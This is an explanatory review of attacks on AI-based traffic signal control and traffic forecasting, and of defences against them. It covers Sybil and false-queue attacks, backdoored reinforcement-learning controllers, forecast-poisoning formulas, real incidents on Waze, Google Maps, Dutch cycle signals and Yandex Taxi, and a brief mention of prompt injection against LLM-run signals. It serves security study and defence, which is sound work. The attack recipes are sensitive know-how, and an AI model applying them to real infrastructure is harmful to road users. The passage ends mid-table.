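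The colluding cars also used reinforcement learning. Each used its own policy to decide how many cars to imitate, based on the time, the next junction and the traffic around it. It also exchanged messages with other colluders heading for the same junction. The cars could not see the controllers' policies. They trained for about 3,000 simulated episodes, with a reward that depended only on the group's waiting time.

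The table shows the average waiting time in seconds, over five randomly chosen groups of 30.

| What the 30 cars reported | Their own wait | Other drivers' wait |
|---|---|---|
| One car each (honest) | 15.33 | 25.31 |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 3.11 | 34.69 |
| Always ten | 1.95 | 37.59 |
| A number chosen by the learned policy | 1.15 | 40.93 |

The 30 colluders saved 14.18 seconds each, or about 425 seconds in total. The other 463 drivers lost 15.62 seconds each, or about 7,230 seconds in total, which is about 17 times what the colluders saved.

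However, the harm to other drivers varied widely between groups. Their average wait under the learned attack ranged from 22.01 to 51.76 seconds. In the group with the lowest figure, they waited less than the 25.34 seconds they had waited when every car was honest. Some drivers may have waited less because the colluders had no reason to delay anyone, and a longer green for one colluder also serves the cars around it. The colluders' own average wait varied much less, from 0.77 to 1.47 seconds across all five groups.

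Even a modest lie shortened the colluders' waits. In one of the five groups, they waited 14.83 seconds when honest and 6.07 seconds when each could pose as at most three cars. Larger groups gained less per person because colluders on crossing roads compete for the same green light. Each colluder saved about 19 seconds of travel time in a group of five, compared with about 14 seconds in a group of 30. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*, the 2023 journal version by Qu and colleagues, also concludes that the effect weakens as more cars join.

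They also suggest that operators could update the controllers often, since 1,000 training episodes might take a real group of drivers at least a year. This would hinder the learned attack, but the table shows a much easier attack that requires no training. Colluders who always claimed to be ten cars waited only 0.8 seconds longer than those using the learned policy, so, as in Cologne, a simple lie achieved most of the benefit.

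### Whether a cleverer attack does more harm

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) simulated attacks on several learned controllers, at one junction and at several. They tested attackers with inside knowledge of the controller (white-box) and without it (black-box), and congestion increased in both settings. They also tested ways to detect the attacks.

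An attacker who sends false data at every step may be easy to notice, so Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, limited the number of attacks. MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several controllers learn together. Their attacker interferes only at critical moments, when a wrong decision would most reduce the controllers' reward. The researchers report that this significantly worsened performance in SUMO simulations across several junctions.

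Saleh and colleagues tried a similar rule in Cologne and found no effect. It interfered with only about 4% of decisions, and the average wait stayed at 5.2 or 5.3 seconds. Part of the reason is that the rule attacks when the surrogate rates two phases as almost equally good, which was rarely the case. This isn't a fair test of the original attack, because they borrowed one component, applied it to a single junction and didn't retune it. But it does suggest that stealth can make an attack less effective. If the harm comes from keeping a false queue in place for a long time, a few well-chosen falsifications may achieve very little.

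In *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack a traffic signal that did not itself learn. Every five seconds, the signal applied a fixed rule, giving green to the pair of movements with the longest average wait. The program used a Sybil attack, in which one sender poses as many vehicles. At each step it could add up to two false cars, and its reward rose with the total waiting time at the junction. Before the attack, drivers waited less than ten seconds on average in every direction. The program learned to cause much longer waits, and its results levelled off after about 11,000 simulation steps.

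A false car exists only as a radio message, so real drivers would pass straight through its reported position. The SUMO simulator treats every car as solid. When a false car brakes for a red light, the real cars behind it brake too, and the simulation records a delay that could not happen on a street. To prevent this, Irfan and colleagues removed each false car once it braked harder than about 1 metre per second squared. An older attack method without this correction produced longer waits for traffic going straight, and they attribute part of the difference to real cars stuck behind false ones. Any study that inserts false cars into a simulator as ordinary vehicles may exaggerate its results in the same way. Saleh and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the report and keeping false cars out of the simulated traffic.

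### Backdoors in traffic controllers

An attacker needs access to training to plant a backdoor, but may not need to falsify anything afterwards. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted one in the controller of an automated car meant to reduce congestion, not in a traffic signal.

When people drive in a circle and try to keep a steady speed, waves of braking soon appear because each driver reacts a little late to the car in front and then brakes harder to compensate. A single automated car can learn to smooth these waves out. On a simulated ring road 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, it did so in about 50 seconds, and the traffic settled at about 3.8 metres per second.

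The trigger combined three ordinary measurements: the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Wang and colleagues chose values that fit normal traffic, with the automated car's speed centred on 3.94 metres per second, the other car's on 3.35 metres per second and the gap on 12.31 metres. They retrained the controller on ordinary driving data mixed with examples that paired trigger situations with the wrong response. A driver in front can activate the backdoor just by adjusting speed until all three measurements match the trigger.

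In the test, the driver ahead slowed to 3.64 metres per second. The automated car braked sharply, although the clean controller would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later, a second trigger made it speed up again. The stop-and-go waves returned about 20 seconds after that, and some cars stopped completely. A different trigger made the automated car accelerate and crash into the vehicle in front in all 20 simulated runs.

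Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor, because without a trigger the altered controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, against 469.2 for the clean one. The congestion result comes from a closed ring with no exits, side streets or junctions, so it shows that one planted response can restart a traffic wave, but not how far the wave would spread on an open road.

*Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) tested a backdoor triggered by a special driving behaviour. The controller normally accounts for the waiting time of every vehicle around the junction, but once the attacker's car performs the behaviour, the controller accounts only for that car's waiting time. In experiments, the attack worked and had a negligible effect on normal operation.

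The car gets priority similar to an ambulance's, and the other drivers wait. Since the car actually drives in the chosen way, its reports could be truthful, and a system that only checks whether reports are true would not reject them. But someone must first tamper with the training data or supply the altered model, which is much harder than driving past a junction with a radio.

### Networks of junctions

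Most learned controllers in this research are meant to work together, which could either spread an attack or absorb it. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) describes a grid of nine junctions that all use the same policy. Each controller receives 79 numbers. Of these, 64 describe traffic, and the other 15 give the current phase, the time since the last change, and whether the signal is between greens, for its own junction and its four neighbours.

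In this design, a false report at one junction can affect others in two ways. If it changes the lights there, that change becomes part of the neighbouring junctions' observations, even though their own data is genuine. Because all nine junctions share one policy, an attacker who finds a false queue that works at one also has good reason to try it at the others. However, the neighbouring junctions also receive data on real traffic and may respond sensibly to the extra cars. Saleh and colleagues leave open whether a network would contain the disruption or make it worse.

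Newer tests cover larger networks but often assume a more powerful attacker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, used seven simulated road networks derived from real cities to test a defence. Some of their attacks add random noise. Others query the controller and search for the most harmful change. Write *s* for the true observation, *s*′ for the false one and *π* for the policy. One of these attacks solves:

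maximise *D*( *π*(*s*), *π*(*s*′) ), subject to |*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ| ≤ *k* for every number *i*

Here *D* measures how far the controller's choices under the false observation differ from its choices under the true one, and *k* limits the change to each number. This works like the attack on images from the first section, except that the attacker wants to change the controller's decision, whether or not the new decision is the worst one. Another attack seeks the worst decision directly by looking for observations that lead to actions with a low expected reward.

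Both attacks can lower the reported numbers as well as raise them, so real queues can appear shorter or vanish from the report. An attacker who had taken over the roadside sensors or their connection to the controller could do this, but a driver who can only invent cars could not. In Cologne, the wait was 17 seconds with one of these kinds of attacker and 56 seconds with the other. These network tests therefore can't be used to estimate how much damage false vehicle reports would do across a city.

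### Signals run by language models

Some researchers now let large language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose or adjust the signal phases. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) cites several projects in which the model controls the lights directly, and warns that this can lead to unreliable decisions, which could cause congestion or accidents. It favors combining a language model with a conventional controller.

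A language model has no special protection against a false queue. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), the controller receives queue lengths, waiting times, vehicle counts, speeds, lane occupancy and the current phase every ten seconds. This includes everything the Cologne controller used, so an attacker could falsify the same numbers. The design keeps each green light between 10 and 45 seconds long. These limits would stop a deceived model from holding one light green indefinitely, but it could still give the wrong road 45 seconds each time.

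If the model also reads written incident reports, attackers can target it through prompt injection as well. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) points out that hostile text can mislead a model even when the message has a valid cryptographic signature. Similarly, I-SIG's certificates did not prevent false positions from misleading it. According to the paper, language models in vehicle communication systems summarise information, support operators and help with coordination, but are not yet part of safety-critical control.

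Nobody seems to have published measurements of an attack on a traffic signal run by a language model. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) describes security research on language models in transport as limited, with most existing work on vision models for self-driving cars. The false-queue attack would be a good first test, because researchers could run it on a language model and a conventional learned controller at the same simulated junction and compare the added delay.

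## Does false data disrupt traffic outside a simulated junction?

There is little evidence that false data has delayed real traffic, although it has deceived working services by putting false jams on navigation maps and turning lights green for cyclists who did not exist. The clearest case of a real jam came from fake taxi orders in Moscow, an attack that did not require fooling a traffic model. Research on machine-learning traffic forecasts mostly uses recorded data, so it can measure how wrong a forecast becomes but not how drivers would react to it.

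### How a few false readings spread through a forecast

Many forecasting models treat the road network as a graph, with sensors as nodes and links between those close together along the road. A typical model takes the last hour of readings from every sensor and predicts the next hour. Because a jam at one sensor often reaches the next a few minutes later, the model repeatedly mixes each sensor's data with that of its neighbours. This improves the forecast, but it also lets a false reading from one sensor affect the predictions for others.

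In an invented example, a line of sensors measures traffic moving at 60 mph. In each round of mixing, a sensor's new value is half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. An attacker makes sensor A report 20 mph. After one round, the value at the next sensor, B, drops to 50 mph. After two rounds, the value at the sensor beyond it, C, drops to 57.5 mph, although nobody changed the readings from B or C.

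Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, derived an upper limit on this effect. Write *Z* for the values inside the model after *L* rounds of mixing and *Z*′ for the same values under attack. Then:

‖*Z* − *Z*′‖² ≤ (*λβC*)²ᴸ *e*² *n*

Here *n* is the number of falsified sensors, *e* is the largest change allowed to each reading, and *C* is the largest number of links at any sensor. The model fixes *λ* and *β*. The limit on damage doubles when *n* doubles and quadruples when *e* doubles. With two rounds of mixing, doubling *C* multiplies the limit by 16, so a densely linked network could in theory be much more exposed, though actual damage can be far below the limit.

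The researchers measured the damage using five months of speed readings from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone attacking a forecast doesn't yet know the correct answer, as they could with an image, so the researchers used the model's own forecast, plus a little random noise, in its place. They then identified the 10% of sensors with the most influence at that moment and changed those readings in five steps.

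The average error across the network rose from 1.98 to 6.13 mph, an increase of 211%. The paper's headline figure is only 67.8% because the paper divides the increase by the error under attack instead of the normal error. On data from Los Angeles, where the forecast was already much less accurate, the error rose by only 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94 mph.

The Bay Area attacker had access to the model. An attacker with only a surrogate model still raised the error to 4.56 mph. The choice of sensors mattered surprisingly little. In the attack with access to the model, falsifying a random 10% of sensors produced an error of 5.90 mph, nearly as large as the error from falsifying carefully selected ones.

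Some of the error spread to unfalsified sensors. In one illustration, accuracy fell by 60.4% at falsified sensors in the morning peak and by up to about 47% at their neighbours. The network-wide error also suggests that it spread, because the falsified tenth of sensors could have accounted for it alone only if each had an extra error of about 42 mph on average.

But the attacker has to control around 32 sensors across a large urban area at the same time, and the attack allows each reading to change by up to half of the full speed scale. An operator would almost certainly notice if the reported speed on a free-flowing motorway suddenly halved, although Liu and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible to people, a term borrowed from image attacks.

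### One corridor instead of a whole city

An attacker with a practical motive would probably care about one road, perhaps to make a rival route look slow or to push drivers past a particular place. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that earlier studies missed this because they gave attackers too many sensors and scored the attacks on a network-wide average.

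In one of Zhang's Bay Area tests, the attacker falsified five connected sensors. Graph WaveNet, the model Liu and colleagues had attacked, had its error at those sensors rise from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If no other sensor was affected, this increase adds less than 0.07 mph to the average error across all 325 sensors, so an operator watching that average would barely notice the change. Another model's error reached 29 mph on the same corridor.

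Zhang's main attack has no fixed limit on the size of a change. Instead, the false readings have to look like a real traffic jam. The attacker searches for readings that minimise:

(distance between the forecast and a made-up jam) + 0.02 × (total size of the changes) + 1.0 × (disagreement with neighbouring sensors) + 0.3 × (abruptness over time)

The first term pushes the forecast towards low speeds. The others penalise large changes, sudden jumps, and a slow reading surrounded by fast ones. The attacker therefore also alters readings from the sensors next to the corridor, so the slowdown fades gradually.

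In a case study, traffic was actually moving at 68.1 mph, but the attacker falsely reported a slowdown to 58.6 mph. The unprotected model then forecast a jam at 31 mph. Over five miles, that would raise the predicted travel time from about 4.4 to 9.7 minutes.

Zhang gives a smaller figure, a 26% increase in travel time, which corresponds to the 53.9 mph forecast from a model already trained on examples of this attack. Zhang considers 26% enough to trigger rerouting. This is plausible, but the experiment included no navigation service and no drivers who could take another road.

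A basic check on the output could also have caught some of the larger errors in the study. On the Los Angeles data, one unprotected model had an average corridor error of 105 mph, so its forecasts must have included speeds far outside the normal range. The main results also assume white-box access. When Zhang used surrogates, the forecasts still got worse, but by less.

These are evasion attacks, but transport researchers often call them poisoning too, which makes the literature confusing to search.

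### False phone reports and estimated queues

The Princeton warning concerned false data in the reports that phones send to map companies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, describe the same weakness (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems). They say that any malicious user of a service such as Google Maps, or any user with a hacked device, could share false travel data. However, they tested their attack on a program that detects lane changes, so the paper gives no figure for congestion.

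An earlier paper from the same University of Washington group, *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. It describes an attack on a program that estimates the queue at a traffic light from the movements of phones or connected cars. Each vehicle reports when it passed a point before the junction and how long it took to get through.

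The first driver to reach a red light waits longest, and later arrivals wait less. In each signal cycle, the program fits a straight line to the reports:

delay = *b* + *w* × arrival time

The slope *w* is negative, so the line falls to zero at −*b*/*w*, when a newly arriving car would no longer have to wait. The estimated queue length is proportional to −*b*/*w*. Because the program fits a new line in every cycle, false reports corrupt the data it learns from, so the attack is data poisoning in the strict sense.

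Suppose three cars arrive after 0, 10 and 20 seconds and wait 40, 20 and 0 seconds. The line is 40 − 2*t*, which reaches zero at 20 seconds. An attacker changes the first delay to 34 seconds and the last to 6. The new line is 34 − 1.4*t*, which reaches zero at about 24.3 seconds, so the program estimates a queue 21% longer. The average delay is still 20 seconds, so a check on the average would not reveal the change. (These numbers are invented.)

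The researchers again found, in data from a real junction, that false reports from the front or back of the queue did the most damage. They kept each false report plausible by requiring cars to follow each other at realistic intervals. Three standard methods for fitting data with outliers failed to identify the false reports or correct the estimate.

The next test used a simulated junction, where the controller set the lights using the estimated queues. False estimates on one approach increased total delay by an average of 8% in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic. They had no effect in light traffic because no queue formed.

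In Cologne, by contrast, the relative harm was greatest when roads were quiet. Attackers there could invent cars, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly altered reports from real ones, which leaves little to exaggerate when the queue is short. An 8% or 15% increase adds delay but is far from gridlock. These figures are also for an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the estimation method, so they are closer to a worst case than to what someone with a few phones could do.

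### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert showed that someone could mislead a live traffic map without knowing anything about its software. He pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and streets with hardly any traffic turned from green to red on Google Maps.

The phones reported their true positions as they moved slowly along the street, and Google's software wrongly treated them as vehicles in a jam. All of them would have passed a check of their positions. Weckert didn't break into any system. It isn't clear whether he deceived a learned model or an ordinary calculation, because Google doesn't disclose exactly how it colours the roads on its maps.

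Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*, drawing on other press reports, says that the phones had to keep moving up and down the same street for the trick to work, and that the false jam disappeared when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past. If so, one real driver could cancel the effect of 99 phones, and the trick would be hard to repeat on a busy road.

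It is much less certain whether any driver changed course. Digital Trends reported that Google Maps sent drivers in the area to other streets, and the Japan Media Arts Festival, which gave the work an award, also describes it as sending cars along another route. Navigation apps normally respond this way when a street is marked red. But nobody seems to have counted cars on the surrounding streets before and during the walk, which would be necessary to confirm that drivers were diverted.

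Drivers who ignore a false traffic warning correct the map by passing through at normal speed. But if the app sends its users elsewhere, fewer are left to correct it, and the detour gets real extra traffic. A handcart on a nearly empty street can't show which effect would be stronger in a busy city.

Google responded lightly and did not dispute that the map had been wrong. According to Android Authority, the company said it loved creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". A spokesperson told CarAdvice that traffic data came from several sources, including anonymised phone locations and contributions from users. Google could already tell cars from motorcycles in countries including India, Indonesia and Egypt.

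Software could replace the cart. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) warns that an attacker could falsify the positions of many real phones in a crowded place, so that a navigation app registers them on a road somewhere else. The phones' owners would not need to take part. The paper calls large-scale use of such methods a matter of time.

### Virtual cars on Waze

A separate team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already tested software-only cars on Waze, a live navigation app (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*). Waze had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. It estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones and lets users report accidents, closures and police. The team ran the app on simulated phones that could send Waze any location and speed.

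To keep real drivers out of the tests, the researchers chose remote roads, usually worked between 3 and 5 in the morning, and stopped if another Waze user came near, which happened twice.

A single virtual car driving slowly was enough to create a jam on the Waze map if no real Waze user was nearby. This worked on three roads in Texas and 18 in five other US states and British Columbia. On roads with speed limits of 65, 45 and 25 mph, Waze showed congestion when the estimated speed fell below 40, 20 and 15 mph, respectively.

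On a road with real users, the false cars have to outvote them. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars past the same spot and inferred how Waze combined their speeds:

displayed speed = (*M* × *n*₁ + *A* × *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and *M* is their speed, *n*₂ is the number in the smaller group, and *A* is the average speed of all the cars. The formula gives extra weight to the larger group.

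If three real cars pass at 65 mph while two fake ones report 10 mph, the average is 43 mph, but the formula gives 56 mph, well above the threshold for congestion. With two real cars and three fake ones, the average is 32 mph and the formula gives about 19 mph. The formula protects the map against a few odd readings, but an attacker can exploit it by creating enough fake cars to form a majority, which is easy when each car is a piece of software.

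A false jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if no other car passed. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars returned every ten minutes while two fast ones represented honest drivers, and the jam lasted throughout. The team also confirmed that Waze would reroute a user around a false jam when it estimated a detour would be quicker.

If the inferred formula is right, these tests exploited an ordinary calculation. The researchers never needed the parameters of a trained model. They deliberately avoided other drivers, so they could not measure any effect on traffic. They did show that false cars could change the directions given by a working app, which Weckert's map alone cannot establish.

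The false accidents, construction and objects on the road that the team reported on Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but their false jams did not. Users could remove a false event by marking it "not there", but the attacker could use more virtual cars to confirm it.

The results apply to Waze as it was in 2016. Google's and Waze's systems may have changed in the ten years since, so the results don't show how either company filters its data now.

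### Cyclists who did not exist

Fake road users have also affected real signals. In August 2020, the Dutch security researchers Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn told the DEF CON hacker conference about two smartphone platforms that could turn a traffic light green sooner by reporting an approaching cyclist.

Neither platform properly checked that a reported cyclist existed, so Neelen and van Duijn could report a steady stream of fake cyclists from any location. The fake reports turned the cyclists' light green or made it turn green sooner, while other road users got a red light. More than ten Dutch municipalities had connected some of their cycle signals to the two platforms.

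The signals' own safety systems still worked, so a fake cyclist could not give conflicting directions a green light at the same time. The likely harm was delay. The researchers showed that they could change the lights, but no one has published a count of the drivers delayed.

The deception involved no AI. The signal followed an ordinary rule and gave priority to a fake cyclist because nothing showed that the data was false. The two researchers did not take over the signal hardware, which a University of Michigan team had done in 2014 with a road agency's permission. A different flaw, reported in the Netherlands in 2024, involved forged radio requests for emergency-vehicle priority.

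The Dutch case is still relevant to learned controllers, because one trained to serve cyclists quickly would have received the same false reports. It might have reacted more or less strongly than the fixed rule, but it would have had no better way to detect that the road was empty.

### Taxis sent to the same street

On 1 September 2022, someone placed a large number of false orders with Yandex Taxi, the largest ride-hailing service in Russia, which sent dozens of drivers to the same area in the west of Moscow. Cars backed up on and around Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a major avenue. Yandex confirmed the attack and said drivers had spent about 40 minutes in traffic because of it. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility.

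This is the clearest case in which false data put real vehicles in each other's way. The orders were false, but the dispatch system sent cars as it would for real customers. Yandex said that its security staff had stopped the attempt and that it had improved its detection of such orders, which suggests that they got past any checks it had at the time. The incident doesn't show that anyone manipulated a learned model, and Moscow's traffic is heavy enough that it's hard to know exactly how much of the delay the attack caused.

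Robotaxis seem an obvious next target because they have no driver to notice that something is odd. In the best-known case so far, a prank in July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered about 50 people at a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo robotaxi at once. The cars arrived and waited, but nobody got in. According to Walz, Waymo then stopped offering rides within two blocks of the street until the next morning.

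The people and their accounts were real, and only their intention to travel was false, so a check on identity or location would not have caught them. The number of participants limited the harm, since each person could summon only one car. An attacker with many fake accounts could get around that limit, as the Moscow case shows, but would face whatever checks the operator makes on payment and unusual demand.

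### What working signal systems take as input

An attacker's opportunities depend on where a signal system gets its data. The table compares the main sources.

| Input | What it provides | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop buried in the road | Whether a vehicle is above it | Someone with access to the loop, its cable or the roadside cabinet |
| Camera | An image in which software finds and counts road users | Someone who can alter the scene or reach the video connection |
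| Radar | The position and speed of nearby objects | Someone with specialised equipment nearby or access to the data connection |
| Phone data | The positions and speeds of app users | Any user, or someone running many fake phones from a distance |

Phone data is the easiest source to falsify from far away because the attacker does not have to go to the junction or break into the network, as they usually would with a loop or a camera. However, one phone normally has little influence among many.

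Zhang argues that an attacker could also use electromagnetic interference to make a traffic loop detect a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one, without touching the loop. Zhang cites three papers in support, which cover sensor systems in general, temperature controllers and analogue sensors. They make the idea credible, but a test on a working traffic loop would be better evidence.

Cities' AI systems differ in which of these sources they use. Surtrac, which began in Pittsburgh, plans green times from vehicles detected at each junction by equipment such as cameras and radar. NoTraffic, another supplier, combines a camera and radar in one roadside unit. In systems like these, learned software often detects the vehicles, while a planning algorithm may decide the timing. An attack could therefore make the vision model miscount vehicles, and the planner would use the false count even if it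 was working correctly.

Google's Green Light project is closer to the Princeton scenario, because it uses driving trends from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings. City engineers review the recommendations before changing the signals. A false jam that lasts half an hour would probably have little effect on a long-term trend. To shift the recommendation, an attacker might have to fake jams at the right times of day for weeks, and then have the result accepted by an engineer who knows the junction.

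As of October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of false data deceiving an AI signal controller on a working road. People have, however, tampered with street equipment. In April 2025, someone replaced the voice messages in pedestrian crossing buttons in several Silicon Valley cities with imitations of technology executives. The traffic lights kept working.

Claims that false data has disrupted traffic outside a simulation need checking. Zhang writes that false data feeds "have already driven signal control into congestion" and cites two sources. One describes the Michigan attack on I-SIG, which took place in a simulator. The other describes Weckert's handcart, which changed a map but did not control any signals. An attack may still have gone unreported, since a city could mistake one for a faulty detector or heavy traffic.

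## What can protect traffic control, and where does protection fail?

Several defences make a false report harder to send, easier to spot or less damaging. However, nobody seems to have published a test in which a signal controller withstood an adaptive attacker (one who already knows the defence). The most dependable protections are old ones, such as hard limits on green times. These work even if nobody notices the attack, but a road can still jam within the limits.

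### What a certificate proves

Before acting on a radio report, roadside equipment first verifies its digital signature, which blocks reports from anyone without a valid certificate. This check also limits how many cars one attacker can invent, except where a single roadside device reports the queue for a whole approach.

The signature doesn't prove that the reported position is true, so one car with a valid certificate could jam the simulated I-SIG junction. Saleh and colleagues point out that an attacker can also use stolen credentials.

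*Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) reports that the communication protocols in traffic cabinets, the roadside boxes that house signal controllers, have no effective encryption or authentication. The paper also warns that complex Sybil attacks, in which one sender poses as many, are hard to detect over wireless networks. It argues that designers should put equal effort into controllers that keep working after the first defences fail.

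### Checking a report against the road

A plausibility check compares a report with what a road can physically do. For example, if a lane can carry about 1,800 cars an hour, or one every two seconds, it can gain only about five cars in ten seconds, so a report of ten more in that time is suspect. The crude attack in Cologne, which always reported the maximum, would fail this check at its first step.

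An attacker could stay within the limit by adding four false cars every ten seconds, which would build a false queue of 20 in 50 seconds. A green light can expose the false queue, because a 30-second green should release about 15 cars and the false ones don't leave. The attacker can get around that too by removing false cars at the rate real ones would leave.

This is why Chen and colleagues doubt that any check based only on a car's own messages would work. I-SIG has no other information about the attacking car, and the attacker can make its reported movements look normal. They suggest comparing the reports with data from sensors that the attacker can't easily control. Many junctions already have detectors buried at the stop line. If a detector counts three cars during a green that should have released 15, the mismatch reveals the false cars even if the attacker withdraws them on schedule.

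However, a stop-line detector can expose a false report only after the delay has happened. In the late-car attack, I-SIG holds a green for a car supposedly due in 40 seconds, and by the time the detector shows that no car arrived, drivers on the cross street have already waited. The detector could still stop the attacker from repeating the trick. Cameras could check a queue further back, but they cost more, and a city that hoped to replace its road sensors with radio reports would have to keep maintaining the sensors. Chen and colleagues left the design of such a detector to future work. Saleh and colleagues propose limits on queue growth and checks between approaches as a simple first filter, but test neither.

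Comparing counts from neighbouring junctions can also help reveal errors. If one junction sends 12 cars down a road in a minute and the next counts 30 arriving from that road, either a side street is unusually busy or a count is wrong. Raphael Stern of the University of Minnesota recommends sharing counts in this way in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, a transport research centre based at the University of Michigan. His team's simulation didn't include this sharing, according to the article.

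The underlying study, *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (connected and automated vehicles) by Stern and Kiani (2026), tested a different kind of sharing, in which controllers pool their rewards. It simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, with real traffic patterns and a separate learned controller at each. The attack added random errors to the vehicle counts at all four. Fewer cars stood still when the controllers pooled their rewards locally than when they pooled them across the whole network. Local pooling may help a controller learn better behaviour, but it doesn't identify a false count. An attacker who can falsify the counts at all four junctions could also make them agree with one another.

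### Looking for a pattern over time

Some false reports look harmless one at a time. An anomaly detector can add up small oddities until they become hard to explain by chance. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, updates a running total *C* at every step:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + anomaly score − allowance)

The anomaly score measures how unusual the latest data looks, and the allowance is set a little above the score's usual level. In an invented example, the score is usually about 1, the allowance is 1.5 and the alarm sounds when *C* reaches 5. An attack that raises the score to 2 adds 0.5 per step, so the alarm sounds after ten steps, or 100 seconds for a controller that decides every ten seconds. An attack that raises the score to 6 triggers the alarm on the second step. But an attacker who knows the settings can avoid triggering it at all by keeping the score at 1.4.

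Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2022), in *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)*, describe an ensemble that combines two detectors of this sequential kind with an autoencoder and a CUSUM-like total. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary data. It rebuilds unusual data badly, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. They tested the ensemble on white-box and black-box attacks, at one junction and at several, and it had the best detection rate of the models they compared. In an earlier paper, the team reported that the ensemble takes little computation and needs no assumption about the type of attack.

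The 2022 report ranks the detectors without giving the detection rate, the delay before an alarm or the rate of false alarms. A city would need those figures to judge whether it could use one. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so even if only one in a thousand set off a false alarm, each junction would produce about nine a day, and a city with 100 junctions would get more than 860. Adding up evidence over time reduces false alarms, as Haydari and colleagues stress, but it also gives the attacker more time before an alarm.

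The tests also don't show whether the ensemble would detect an attack like the one in Cologne, which changed only two of 16 input numbers, the queue lengths on one approach. One of the two attacks tested had to change at least 40% of the controller's inputs to mislead it.

Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues (2021) tested a "slow poisoning" attack, in which false vehicles join the traffic gradually so that the count never jumps. The attack congested one approach to the junction. Their detector flagged it using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that keeps track of earlier readings in a sequence. So a gradual rise can be detectable, at least when the attacker doesn't design it to evade that particular detector. *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025) cautions that methods which look for unusual queues or vehicle occupancy vary in effectiveness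 with the complexity of the traffic.

*Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector designed for I-SIG that uses two neural networks. The first, trained on images of traffic, predicts whether an attack at that moment would probably cause congestion. The second examines the traffic flow to confirm whether congestion followed. The system reports a congestion attack if the first network predicts congestion and the second confirms it. The researchers report that the detector was accurate and fast in their experiments.

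Requiring a yes to both questions should reduce false alarms, but the second answer arrives only once drivers are already queueing. A football crowd that reaches the junction at a vulnerable moment could still cause a false alarm by producing two yeses without any attacker.

### Training a controller to expect false reports

Detection may fail, so some researchers try to make the controller less sensitive to false data. In adversarial training, a controller practises on falsified observations while its reward still depends on the real traffic. In its strictest form, it looks for the policy *π* that solves:

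maximise over *π* the smallest total reward that any allowed false report *d* can cause

The attacker in this formula can change the observation only within set bounds, such as at most 15 extra cars. The controller learns to perform as well as possible under the most damaging change allowed.

Adversarial training can make honest drivers wait longer. If 20 cars are reported waiting on a main road and eight on a cross street, an ordinary controller gives the main road a green light. A controller trained to allow for 15 false cars might count only five on the main road and let the cross street go first. If the report was true, 20 drivers wait so that eight can go. This is an extreme case, since real training would also take into account how often reports are false. Saleh and colleagues list adversarial training among the defences to try next, but good measurements of how much it worsens a signal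 controller's performance in ordinary traffic are hard to find.

Another approach repairs the controller's data instead of changing the controller. Li and colleagues place a system called MDRC between the sensors and the controller. When a separate detector flags a report, MDRC reconstructs the likely traffic state and sends that to the controller. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to predict random noise added to untampered traffic records. In use, the model removes the predicted noise from the suspect report in small steps, guided by the preceding traffic states and the last signal phase. If a sensor stops reporting, MDRC keeps the remaining readings and fills in the missing ones.

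In simulation, average travel time with MDRC was 6.77% lower under attack and 12.75% lower under sensor failure than with RobustLight, a 2025 method that also uses a diffusion model but has to be trained separately for each city. These percentages are averages, and individual results vary widely. The table shows average travel time in seconds for three of the tests.

| Test | Fixed timetable | No defence | RobustLight | MDRC |
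|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller in Jinan, attack that seeks the worst decision | 428 | 521 | 388 | 286 |
| Learned controller in Hangzhou, attack that seeks the largest change in decision | 496 | 314 | 318 | 331 |
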